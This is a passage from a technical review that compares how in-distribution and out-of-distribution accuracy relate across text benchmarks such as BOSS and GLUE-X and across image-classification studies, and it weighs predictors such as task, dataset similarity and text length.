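About 11% of the comments in Civil Comments are toxic, so the score depends mostly on not flagging harmless ones. In AdvCivil, about 81% are toxic, so the score depends mostly on catching them. A model that flags fewer of both toxic and harmless comments therefore tends to score higher on Civil Comments and lower on AdvCivil.

The results for the fully trained models in BOSS are consistent with this. FreeLB in the table is a training method that adds small changes to the model's input vectors.

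| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|
| T5 with FreeLB | 85.63 | 63.55 |
| T5-3B | 86.32 | 60.75 |
| T5 with label smoothing | 86.65 | 57.84 |
| T5 with focal loss | 87.10 | 57.72 |
| T5 | 87.15 | 57.47 |
| T5, the conflicting second set of scores | 88.63 | 50.67 |

The AdvCivil score falls at every step, by about 4.2 points for each point gained on Civil Comments, a far steeper slope than the −0.78 of a text-blind model. But a model that starts flagging more comments can produce a similar slope. Suppose that for every extra 1% of benign comments it flags, it catches an extra 3% of the toxic ones. Its Civil Comments accuracy changes by 0.106 × 3 − 0.894 = −0.58 points and its AdvCivil accuracy by 0.809 × 3 − 0.191 = +2.24 points, a slope of −3.9.

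I would not rely heavily on six models, and there are reasons for doubt. FreeLB trains models to withstand perturbations, so it could help against an attack for reasons unrelated to caution. The table also leaves out the model ensemble, which probably trained badly. It scored 82.99 on Civil Comments and 47.02 on AdvCivil, and including it would remove the negative correlation. If caution alone explained the pattern, the less cautious models should also do better on Implicit Hate, but the six scores there show no trend. Perhaps flagging more tweets catches few extra hateful ones, since many tweets in that dataset contain no obvious slurs.

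Label counts don't explain why the finished T5 scores as low as 57% either. If it catches 80% of the toxic comments in Civil Comments, which is a guess, its ID score implies that it wrongly flags 12% of the benign ones. At those rates it would score about 81% on unaltered comments with AdvCivil's label counts, so the attack would account for the other 24 points. If T5 caught only 60%, the same calculation gives 66%, and the attack would account for 8 points.

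Scoring the models on the original versions of the 823 comments would separate these effects. If the trend also slopes downward on the originals, the label counts are responsible. If it slopes downward only on the altered versions, the attack is responsible, and the spurious-feature explanation becomes much more plausible. Reporting c and w separately for each model would also help and would take no extra work.

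### Paraphrase detection in GLUE-X

In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two sentences have the same meaning. GLUE-X uses each of its two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, as an OOD test for the other, and a set of tweets as an OOD test for both.

Yang and colleagues call ID and OOD performance inversely correlated on MRPC in their main text, but in their appendix they call the linear correlation "extremely weak" on both MRPC and QQP. The scores they publish for the 19 models don't support either description very well. In the table below, r is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line.

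| Task | ID scores | OOD scores | r | 95% interval for r | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 84.51 to 92.60 | 57.75 to 72.66 | +0.60 | 0.20 to 0.83 | 1.4 |
| QQP | 88.63 to 90.59 | 64.79 to 77.24 | +0.71 | 0.38 to 0.88 | 4.5 |

Both correlations are positive, and both intervals exclude zero. The line accounts for 36% of the variation in OOD scores on MRPC and 51% on QQP, which is less than for any of the other six tasks but well above zero.

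The MRPC result, though, depends heavily on the three GPT-2 models, which have the lowest ID scores and low OOD scores. Without them, r falls to 0.45, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.77. That interval is consistent with a flat pattern but still not with a strongly negative one.

Some pairs of models make the trend look inverse. RoBERTa-large scores more than three points higher than T5-small on MRPC (92.36 vs. 89.13) but more than six points lower on the OOD data (65.19 vs. 71.63). It also beats the smaller RoBERTa-base on ID data but does worse on OOD data. But most of the scatter comes from differences between model families. The three sizes of T5 have nearly the same OOD scores (71.63, 70.90 and 72.66) and take three of the top four places on the OOD data. The T5 family seems to have an advantage on this shift that doesn't show in its MRPC scores.

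Yang and colleagues think the inverse correlation on MRPC may be due to a limited number of test samples. The OOD test sets are large, with 404,276 pairs in QQP and 16,777 in the Twitter set, but the ID test set, GLUE's validation data for MRPC, has only 408. A score near 90% on that set has a standard error of about 1.5 points, while the standard deviation of the 19 ID scores is 2.1 points. Noise like this makes a trend look flatter but doesn't tend to turn a rising trend into a falling one, so the true correlation on MRPC could well be stronger than 0.60.

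The ID scores on QQP are so close together that the plot is nearly vertical. T5-large has the best QQP score but an OOD score of 72.26, while ELECTRA-large ranks sixth on QQP and scores 77.24 OOD. On MRPC, choosing by ID score picks ELECTRA-large, which scores 2.7 points lower OOD than the best choice, T5-large. Choosing by ID score is better than choosing at random, but could easily miss the best model.

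### Negative results in other published work

Teney and colleagues searched earlier papers for negative patterns and found that authors often hadn't remarked on them. Their main text example is natural language inference (NLI). They report a clear negative pattern on three NLI benchmarks in a table from *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), and a positive one for question answering in the same paper. They attribute the difference to a more severe shift in the NLI test sets.

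Another difference that could matter as much is what each point represents on a plot of OOD against ID accuracy. Gokhale and colleagues compared ways of changing the training data: adding datasets, adding altered copies of examples, debiasing, and filtering, which removes some examples. Each point is one of these treatments, several of which are meant to stop models from using shortcuts. Earlier work had found that filtering improves OOD accuracy on NLI. If it also lowers ID accuracy, as one would expect when a model loses shortcuts that work on the ID test, the plot slopes down. On question answering, Gokhale and colleagues found that filtering hurts OOD accuracy, so the same drop in ID accuracy would give a positive slope.

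The inverse pattern in NLI is evidence that a developer can sometimes gain OOD accuracy by giving up ID accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that the ordinarily trained model with the best ID score will do worst OOD. As in any calculation of effective robustness, the treated models shouldn't determine the slope of the line.

Gokhale and colleagues also found that adding training data, either from other datasets or from altered copies, improved both OOD accuracy and resistance to adversarial attacks. A trade-off between the two is therefore avoidable in at least some cases.

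Teney and colleagues report another case from their own experiments on the arXiv dataset of WildTime, a benchmark for shifts over time. They trained models with five methods and ten random seeds each and plotted the scores after every epoch. ID and OOD accuracy traded off against each other, both between methods and between epochs of the same method, so stopping training at the best ID score meant missing the best OOD score. This is a better example of a negative pattern than the NLI table because the trade-off also appears within ordinary training runs. But two of the five methods, class balancing and an adjustment for label shift, change how often a model predicts each label. Some of the difference between methods could therefore come from label counts, as in AdvCivil.

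## How the text results compare with image classification

Researchers have plotted far more image classifiers than language models. Nearly all the early image plots showed straight lines, but later ones include vertical stripes, curves and falling trends. So part of the contrast between the two fields comes from comparing hard text shifts with the mildest image shifts.

### Where image classifiers fall on a line

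Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations of them and many of their training checkpoints. They trained many of the models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The table lists most of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution pairs for which they report a linear fit, with R² on probit axes.

| Training data | What changes in the OOD test | Models | R² |
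|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | new photos, collected by nearly the same procedure (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | photos from another collection (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | new photos, collected by nearly the same procedure (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (object poses) | lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
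| FMoW (satellite images) | later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the model size, regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) or training algorithm moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99. The same was true when scoring networks after each epoch and when training on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, falls on the line.

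Some shifts did not produce such a line. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue that may include tumour, and its OOD test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44.

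Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or FMoW performed better both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, but stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's variety of camera angles helps with new wildlife cameras, while satellite images are always taken from straight above.

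They also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without any training on it, since ImageNet covers the same classes. These models formed a line closer to the diagonal but still below it. So some of the usual drop comes from training on the ID data, and some probably comes from the new photos being harder for current models, though people score about the same on both sets.

### Why a line might appear at all

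Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple setting. There are two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on μ for one label and on −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ and predicts the sign of the sum. If θ has length 1, its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so

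probit(ID) = θ·μ / σ

The shift moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the standard deviation to γσ. Substituting these gives

probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely the weights align with Δ, and in high dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. With 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003, so the second term is close to zero for every classifier. Miller and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.7 and γ = 1, where a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should get about 82% on the shifted data, whatever its weights are. Nearest neighbours and other nonlinear methods followed the same trend in the simulation, although the proof doesn't cover them.

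The theory also implies that 50% in-distribution accuracy corresponds to 50% out-of-distribution accuracy, so on the probit scale a shift can change the line's slope but not its intercept. The question answering trends don't fit this, since their slopes are near 1 and their intercepts are well below zero. But question answering is scored by F1 on free text, which is very different from the balanced two-label task in the theory.

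The theory is more useful for seeing what can break a line, and Miller and colleagues give three ways:

- Someone who knows the models chooses the direction Δ. Then θ·Δ is no longer near zero, and it differs from model to model.
- The pretraining data contains information about Δ, so pretrained models can sit above the line.
- The shift changes how the numbers vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a photo are usually similar, but random noise treats each pixel separately. When the team gave the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

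The first two apply directly to BOSS. It includes adversarial test sets and favors datasets on which a trained model scored badly, which is a mild version of choosing Δ based on the models. Its models were also pretrained on a great deal of web text, some of which must resemble the OOD datasets.

### 172 image pairs, and no falling trend

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested whether in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance are usually linearly related. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, on 36 datasets. The datasets cover ten tasks and form 172 within-task pairs. The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance depended mostly on the task.

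| Task | Pairs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SVIRO (back seats of ten car models) | 90 | almost all vertical |
| DomainNet (photos, sketches, clip art and other styles) | 30 | rising |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 12 | rising |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 12 | rising or vertical |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 12 | rising or vertical |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in four places) | 12 | flat near zero, or a shapeless cloud |
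| Camelyon17 | 1 | vertical |
| FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1 (cell images) | 3 | rising |

Based on the list of datasets, between 45 and 69 of the 172 pairs (26% to 40%) show a clear rising trend, depending on how many of the PACS and VLCS pairs do. This understates how common rising trends are, because more than half the pairs come from one set of computer-generated car interiors. Five of the ten tasks show a rising trend in all their pairs. These trends need not be linear, since Wenzel and colleagues require only a clear functional relationship.

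The rank correlation between ID and OOD error, which compares only the ordering of the models, averaged 0.49 across the tasks, much weaker than the 2021 table of R² values would suggest. ID accuracy was still the best predictor of OOD accuracy computable from a single dataset, though accuracy on another OOD dataset for the same task was a better one.

They never saw a falling trend, and concluded that maximising ID accuracy remains a good strategy for OOD accuracy.

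### How the choice of models can hide a falling trend

Teney and colleagues thought researchers had missed cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises because of how they sample models. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds for Camelyon17, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. When these are plotted separately for each pretrained network, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises in nearly every plot, though over a narrow range of ID accuracy.

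To widen the range, they trained 24 copies of the last layer at once, with a penalty whenever two copies relied on the same features. The resulting models extend the falling trend. In some panels, OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy and peaks somewhere in the middle, and models past the peak improve only on the ID data.

The penalty makes this evidence harder to interpret. It pushes models away from the usual solution, which produces models that nobody would normally train, much like the robustness treatments in NLI. But out-of-distribution performance also falls as in-distribution performance rises among the ordinary models, so the penalty can't be the only cause of this trend.

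Each of Wenzel and colleagues' plots covers nine architectures, three kinds of image augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and four combinations of learning rate and training time, chosen to include the best for each architecture. Each plot therefore has at most 108 points and very few training lengths, and differences between architectures can hide a small decline within each one. Teney and colleagues also describe a benchmark on which every method had been tuned for ID accuracy and reached 98% to 99%. Its creators reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but the tuning had left almost no variation in ID accuracy with which to detect one.

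On Camelyon17, one study found a scattered cloud of points, another a vertical line and a third a downward slope. All three used the same hospitals and labels, and only the models differed.

It is less clear how far the finding generalises. Teney and colleagues tried five more datasets and report inverse correlations "to different extent" on four, including the dataset of paper abstracts and Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the link between bird type and background reverses in the test data. Waterbirds showed a clear trade-off. Yearbook portraits showed a mostly positive trend, with a small trade-off among the best models. Hospital records showed a positive trend.

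The fourth is Civil Comments, the toxicity dataset BOSS trains on. ID and OOD scores peaked at different epochs when the team fine-tuned a small BERT, but the trade-off was minimal when they trained only a final layer. OOD performance here means accuracy on the worst-scoring group of comments, with groups defined by label and the identity mentioned, so the common label doesn't count more than the rare one. The measure still depends on how readily a model flags comments, because flagging fewer raises accuracy on benign groups and lowers it on toxic ones.

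Teney and colleagues attribute the range of patterns to the size of the shift. With a small shift, almost every useful feature stays useful, and ID and OOD accuracy rise together. A larger shift makes more features spurious, so models with similar ID accuracy differ in OOD accuracy, or OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. With an extreme shift, hardly anything models learn helps on OOD data.

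They call this ordering informal, and they don't measure shift size. Wenzel and colleagues measured something close to it, the share of ID accuracy that models lose on the OOD data. The correlation between ID and OOD error did not clearly depend on that share. A large drop may simply mean that the OOD test is hard, which lowers every model's score without changing their order. Teney and colleagues' argument depends on whether features reverse their meaning, which the size of the drop doesn't show.

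### Curves that the probit scale cannot straighten

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied a shift in which the same kinds of image appear in different proportions. Suppose that most cats in the training photos are indoors and most dogs outdoors. The photos that fit this rule are the majority and the others the minority. If the majority supplies 90% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data, then

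ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

They trained 500 models on each of six image datasets and plotted majority against minority accuracy. The points lie close to one curve, which they call a "moon shape". On datasets with a strong shortcut, minority accuracy first falls and then rises as majority accuracy improves. Here is what such a curve does to the ID-OOD plot, with invented numbers:

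| Model | Majority | Minority | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Relies on the background | 75 | 15 | 69 | 45 |
| Mostly recognises the animal | 95 | 70 | 92.5 | 82.5 |

This relationship is V-shaped. OOD accuracy falls while ID accuracy rises whenever accuracy on the minority group drops by more than accuracy on the majority group rises, but by less than nine times as much. With a weaker shortcut, minority accuracy would drop less, and the same mechanism would produce a bend instead of a V.

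Image classifiers can also produce V-like and bent trends. Probit axes straightened the curve on the three datasets without a shortcut, but not on the three with a shortcut.

Liang and colleagues then varied how strongly the shortcut was linked to the label. The task was to classify images from four CIFAR-10 classes as air or land, with animal or vehicle as the shortcut. Every version had 10,000 images, with 5,000 per label and 6,000 vehicles. The trend curved more as the link grew stronger. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on MNLI, varying how often word overlap goes with entailment while keeping everything else fixed. It would be the most direct test of the distractor explanation for the V on WANLI.

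The curve also appeared among models trained for the same number of epochs, and among both pretrained models and those trained from scratch. A bend can therefore occur without a change in what one network learns over time.

### Wrong labels can reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found another cause, which is training on wrong labels until the model has memorised them. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images whose region was a shortcut to the label. In one version the team also corrupted labels with probability 0.5. The results were:

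- With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together.
- With corrupted labels that the networks fitted perfectly, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.
- With corrupted labels that the networks did not fit perfectly, for example because training stopped early, the trend rose again but was weaker than with clean labels.

In a second experiment, on handwritten digits with misleading colours, the trend also changed from rising to falling as the noise increased. Neither shortcuts nor noise alone reversed the trend.

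A likely reason is that a network has to find something unusual about each mislabelled image to memorise it, and that detail is seldom relevant to the task. The network therefore gives weight to many irrelevant features. The small errors they cause mostly cancel out on ID data, but add up if a shift pushes the features in a harmful direction.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose that a classifier gives equal weight to n irrelevant features, that the shift moves each one against the prediction by 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that no example's score is more than five times a single weight. Their bound on the chance that the shift makes a correct positive prediction wrong is then

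1 − exp(−n(0.3 − 5/n)² / 2)

This is at least 2% for n = 20, 63% for n = 50 and 99.9% for n = 200. More training data can reduce OOD accuracy, because at the same noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the simulations, larger noisy datasets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

Text datasets are not so noisy that half their labels are wrong, but annotators often disagree about toxicity and entailment, and large language models can memorise a small fine-tuning set. Reporting training accuracy next to the ID and OOD scores would show whether the models in BOSS had memorised their training data.

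### Comparing text and images point by point

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Choice of OOD test sets | Models | Trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | repeated data collection, other benchmarks, artificial changes, real shifts | thousands, mostly trained from scratch | mostly straight on probit axes |
| Wenzel and colleagues | pairings within existing collections | nine pretrained architectures | rising in half the tasks, never falling |
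| Yuan and colleagues (BOSS) | partly for low scores | T5 or DeBERTa, pretrained | eight called linear, three bent, three V-shaped, one falling |
| Yang and colleagues (GLUE-X) | mostly existing, popular datasets | 19 pretrained models | mostly rising |

Linear relationships between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance aren't clearly rarer in text than in images. They make up about a third to a half of the BOSS pairs, depending on how one classifies sentiment, while OOD performance rises throughout with ID performance in half of Wenzel and colleagues' image tasks. The near-perfect lines for images come largely from OOD tests that repeat the original data collection. Text behaves the same way under this kind of shift, since the new SQuAD questions about Wikipedia also gave a nearly perfect line. Wenzel and colleagues warn against generalising from adversarially constructed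 test sets, and by that standard several of the BOSS pairs can't be treated as typical.

A tight linear fit also makes robustness harder to measure. Miller and colleagues note that earlier work tried many robustness methods on ImageNet-V2 and FMoW without improving on ordinary training. When R² is 0.996, a model's OOD score adds almost no information beyond its ID score. Such a test set helps estimate accuracy on similar new data, but it hardly separates robust models from merely accurate ones. BOSS's harder pairs leave more room for models to differ in robustness.

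Linear fits have a lower R² for text than for images partly because the text models' ID scores are more similar. Suppose that OOD scores rise one for one with ID scores and scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the ID scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 0.99. If their standard deviation is 2 points, as on the MRPC paraphrase task in GLUE-X, R² is only 0.5, even though the relationship is the same. The image studies include weak classifiers and networks trained on 1% of the data, so their ID scores cover a wider range.

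The text and image slopes agree better than the plots suggest. Of the nine architectures whose average errors Wenzel and colleagues list, data-efficient image transformers (DeiT) do best, with 89.9% ID and 63.6% OOD accuracy, and DenseNet does worst, with 85.5% and 55.7%. A line through all nine has a slope of 1.65 in percentages, with an R² of 0.90, and a slope of about 0.9 on the probit scale. GLUE-X's slope drops similarly, from 1.20 to 0.80. In both fields, the more accurate finished models lose fewer percentage points on unfamiliar data, but most of that advantage disappears on the probit scale.

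The shallow slopes in BOSS have no match in the image results, although a fair comparison would require replotting Yuan and colleagues' points on probit axes. Probit axes won't be enough where labels are unevenly distributed. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which draws similar plots for tabular data, also plots macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) on both axes, since accuracy may not be sensitive enough to class imbalance.

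Model size may affect the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy differently in text than in images. On CIFAR-10, larger and smaller networks fall on the same line. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the image, reports that larger transformers in one family (DeiT3) have higher OOD accuracy, but only because their ID accuracy is higher. After controlling for ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36. In BOSS, the larger T5 models fell on a separate line in sentiment analysis, and T5-3B gained far more on ANLI than on MNLI. But no text benchmark has varied size as widely as the image studies have varied architecture.

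Pretraining is a clearer difference between the fields, since neither BOSS nor GLUE-X includes a model trained from scratch. Linear trends can still appear among pretrained models, as all of Wenzel and colleagues' networks were pretrained too. But pretraining does change how ID and OOD accuracy move during training. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained image models sat above the line early in fine-tuning, with OOD accuracy rising faster than ID accuracy, and returned to it by the end. Yuan and colleagues report bends in the opposite direction for question answering. But Awadalla and colleagues found a loss of effective robustness on logit axes, which agrees with the image results, so the two text studies probably differ because of their axes, and perhaps their models.

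Of the differences between the text and image results, those in labelling are the least likely to come from method. A photo of a frog gets the same label in CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, but whether a comment is toxic, or a group counts as an organisation, depends on the annotators' instructions, which differ between text datasets. Label frequencies also vary more in text. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, whereas the toxicity test sets in BOSS range from mostly benign to mostly toxic. Such a reversal could also make OOD performance fall as ID performance rises on images, but it is more common in the text datasets that people have paired. Relabelling a few hundred examples from WNUT or Implicit Hate under the ID dataset's instructions would show how much of the drop in performance comes from differing label definitions.

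## Which properties of task and shift predict the pattern

A developer who knew the pattern in advance would know whether to trust ID scores when choosing a model. Ideally, something easy to measure, such as how similar the two datasets are, would predict the pattern. The fifteen BOSS pairs allow a rough test of several possible predictors.

| Task (ID dataset) | OOD dataset | Pattern | Similarity | ID score | OOD score | Drop | Adversarial | Length ratio |
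|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Amazon) | DynaSent | linear | 57.30 | 90.94 | 47.38 | 43.6 | yes | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (Amazon) | SemEval | linear | 24.74 | 90.94 | 49.90 | 41.0 | no | 0.36 |
| Sentiment (Amazon) | SST | linear | 33.70 | 90.94 | 75.16 | 15.8 | no | 0.34 |
| Toxicity (Civil Comments) | AdvCivil | negative | 95.17 | 87.15 | 57.47 | 29.7 | yes | 1.38 |
| Toxicity (Civil Comments) | Implicit Hate | linear | 69.05 | 87.15 | 63.77 | 23.4 | no | 0.33 |
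| Toxicity (Civil Comments) | ToxiGen | linear | 62.09 | 87.15 | 68.83 | 18.3 | no | 0.36 |
| NLI (MNLI) | ANLI | V-shaped | 16.27 | 89.40 | 36.19 | 53.2 | yes | 2.8 |
| NLI (MNLI) | ContractNLI | V-shaped | 3.62 | 89.40 | 37.06 | 52.3 | no | 89 |
| NLI (MNLI) | WANLI | V-shaped | 85.23 | 89.40 | 63.32 | 26.1 | no | 0.91 |
| NER (Few-NERD) | CoNLL | linear | 73.76 | 79.89 | 69.10 | 10.8 | no | 0.55 |
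| NER (Few-NERD) | E-NER | linear | 42.29 | 79.89 | 48.01 | 31.9 | no | 1.41 |
| NER (Few-NERD) | WNUT | linear | 45.74 | 79.89 | 45.45 | 34.4 | no | 0.74 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | AdvQA | bent | 96.29 | 93.14 | 51.19 | 42.0 | yes | 0.93 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | NewsQA | bent | 51.98 | 93.14 | 63.77 | 29.4 | no | 4.0 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | SearchQA | bent | 69.22 | 93.14 | 37.47 | 55.7 | no | 5.2 |

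The patterns and the SimCSE similarity scores come from Yuan and colleagues. The length ratio is the average length of the OOD test texts divided by that of the ID test texts, measured on premises for NLI and passages for question answering.

### Similarity, size of drop and adversarial origin

Similarity between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data predicts little about the pattern. In NLI, the similarities range from 3.62 to 85.23, yet all three pairs show a V-shaped pattern. These similarities are comparable only with one another, because Yuan and colleagues used a different version of SimCSE for NLI and gave it only the premises. They changed versions because the usual one had been trained on NLI data.

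Among the other twelve pairs, Implicit Hate (69.05) is linear and SearchQA (69.22) is bent. Labeling every pair below 80 linear and the rest non-linear is right for ten of the twelve, while labeling them all linear is right for eight. But the two additional correct labels are for AdvCivil and AdvQA, which people built from the ID dataset to be difficult, and one of these is negative while the other is bent.

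The AdvQA score shows why the similarity measure is weak. AdvQA consists of new questions about SQuAD passages, but Yuan and colleagues compared only the passages, so the score of 96.29 does not reflect the change in questions.

Similarity doesn't reliably predict OOD scores either. Yuan and colleagues also report scores for the candidate datasets they rejected, so the test can include datasets they didn't select for difficulty. The correlation between similarity to the ID dataset and the trained model's score is +0.39 for the six sentiment candidates, −0.41 for the seven in toxicity and −0.52 for the seven in question answering. With so few datasets, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, but a useful measure should at least have the same sign in all three tasks.

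The size of the drop predicts the pattern slightly better. The four smallest drops all belong to linear pairs and the three largest to non-linear ones, but the types are mixed in between. NewsQA (29.4 points) is bent, AdvCivil (29.7) is negative and E-NER (31.9) is linear. AdvQA is bent, but its drop lies between those of SemEval and DynaSent, which are both linear with drops of more than 40 points. The best cut-off sorts eleven of the fifteen pairs correctly into linear and non-linear. Measuring the drop on the probit scale doesn't separate the difficult cases, since it is 1.40 for DynaSent and 1.46 for AdvQA.

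Whether a dataset is adversarial does not predict which pattern will appear. The four adversarial datasets, DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdvQA, each show a different pattern. This may be because adversarial datasets are made in quite different ways. For example, AdvCivil came from an automated attack, while people wrote the questions in AdvQA.

### A length rule that fits too well

Text length looks like a much better predictor at first. If we call a pair linear whenever its OOD texts are less than about 0.8 times as long as its ID texts, we classify fourteen of the fifteen pairs correctly, missing only E-NER. The rule even separates AdvCivil from the other two toxicity pairs.

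The rule is plausible because models often do poorly on inputs longer than those they trained on. But it deserves little trust, because it was chosen after seeing the results, and with only fifteen pairs, some property will eventually fit if enough are tried. It also can't distinguish a bend from a V. Much of its success depends on the sentiment pairs, where Amazon reviews are about three times as long as the OOD texts, and the plots for those pairs need two lines. If those pairs count as bent, the rule is right for only eleven of the fifteen.

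Researchers could easily test the effect of passage length by cutting the NewsQA passages to SQuAD's length, keeping the sentence with the answer, and replotting the same models. If the bend disappeared, length would be part of the cause.

### Task, and everything that changes with it

The task alone predicts the pattern for fourteen of the fifteen pairs, all except AdvCivil. The total is the same whether sentiment counts as linear or bent, because its three pairs show similar patterns.

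But the comparison overstates how well task predicts the pattern, because the rule assigns each task the pattern most common among its own pairs. A stricter test predicts each pair's pattern from the other two pairs in its task. This test gets twelve pairs right and one wrong (AdvCivil). It makes no prediction for Implicit Hate or ToxiGen, because in each case the other two pairs disagree. The rule also makes no prediction for a new task, such as summarisation.

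The larger problem is that BOSS has one ID dataset per task. "NLI" in the table always means a T5 trained on MNLI and scored by accuracy, and "NER" always means a DeBERTa trained on Few-NERD and scored by F1, so the task, model, training data or metric could be responsible for the pattern. The three pairs in a task also share the same trained models and ID scores, so a peculiarity of those models would appear in all three plots. The fifteen pairs are therefore closer to five independent observations than to fifteen.

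Other results suggest that the task doesn't fully explain the pattern. GLUE-X also trains on MNLI, but its finished models follow a straight line on milder shifts. Awadalla and colleagues found that the trend for SQuAD models depends on the test set: it bends on DROP and is a flatter line on SearchQA.

A benchmark could separate these factors by varying them independently:

- **Training data.** Train NLI models on MNLI, SNLI and WANLI in turn, and test each on the other two and on ANLI. If the V comes from the task, it should appear whatever the training set. If it comes from shortcuts in MNLI, it should disappear when the models train on something else.
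- **Score.** Use an all-or-nothing score everywhere, such as exact match for question answering and the share of sentences with every name correct for NER, and plot all the results on probit axes.
- **Model.** Use DeBERTa for all five tasks, since it can label texts, label words and mark a stretch of a passage. T5 would be a poor choice because even T5-3B did badly on NER.
- **Difficulty.** Include the mild shifts that Yuan and colleagues rejected, such as SQuAD Shifts and SNLI, so that easy and hard shifts appear within one task.

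Most of the data already exists. SNLI, MNLI and WANLI each have over 100,000 training examples. Besides SQuAD and AdvQA, Yuan and colleagues converted five question-answering datasets into SQuAD's format, each with more than 60,000 training questions. NLI and question answering would be the best places to start because their patterns differ and both have several large datasets.

### What the choice of model changes

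The same pair of datasets can also give different trends for different models. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this on fourteen datasets: three for NLI, three for sentiment and eight for question answering. A more sample-efficient model needs fewer ID training examples to reach the same ID score. It might also be more robust, since it has had less opportunity to learn the quirks of the ID data. For example, a model that never sees the word "cat" in SNLI's training data can't learn that "cat" tends to go with contradiction in that dataset.

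To test this, Liu and colleagues trained each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results. This gave them the OOD score at any given ID score, so they could compare two models at equal ID performance. They tried three ways to improve sample efficiency:

| Change | NLI | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a natural-language prompt | more robust with few examples | more robust with few examples | not tested |
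| Larger model (five sizes of BERT, from 2 to 24 layers) | little change | more robust | little change |
| More pretraining text (RoBERTa, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens) | more robust | more robust | no significant change |

The entries describe the average over the OOD datasets. Larger models and more pretraining text improved sample efficiency on every task, but only some of these gains came with better robustness. The advantage of prompts disappeared after about 1,000 training examples for NLI and about 130 for sentiment.

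In the BOSS sentiment plots, T5-small follows one line and the larger T5 models another. These could be separate lines or parts of a single curve, with the larger models further along it. On a single curve, larger models wouldn't have higher OOD scores than smaller models with the same ID score. In Liu and colleagues' BERT experiments on sentiment, larger models did have higher OOD scores at the same ID score, which favours separate lines. This evidence is indirect because those experiments used BERT rather than T5, and IMDb as the ID dataset.

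The averages also hide differences between pairs of training and test datasets. Among models trained on SST-2 (single sentences) and tested on IMDb (whole reviews), the larger ones were less robust. Liu and colleagues describe the larger models' IMDb scores as lower in one place and unchanged in another, but effective robustness falls either way because their SST-2 scores rose. They attribute the loss of robustness to text length, since a larger model is no better at handling texts longer than any it trained on. The effect of size therefore reversed when the training and test data changed, even though the task and the kind of model stayed the same. This is further evidence against a rule based on the task alone.

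Pretraining text had a similarly uneven effect. It made no difference to average robustness in question answering, but it helped models trained on SQuAD answer BioASQ's biomedical questions.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labelling rule

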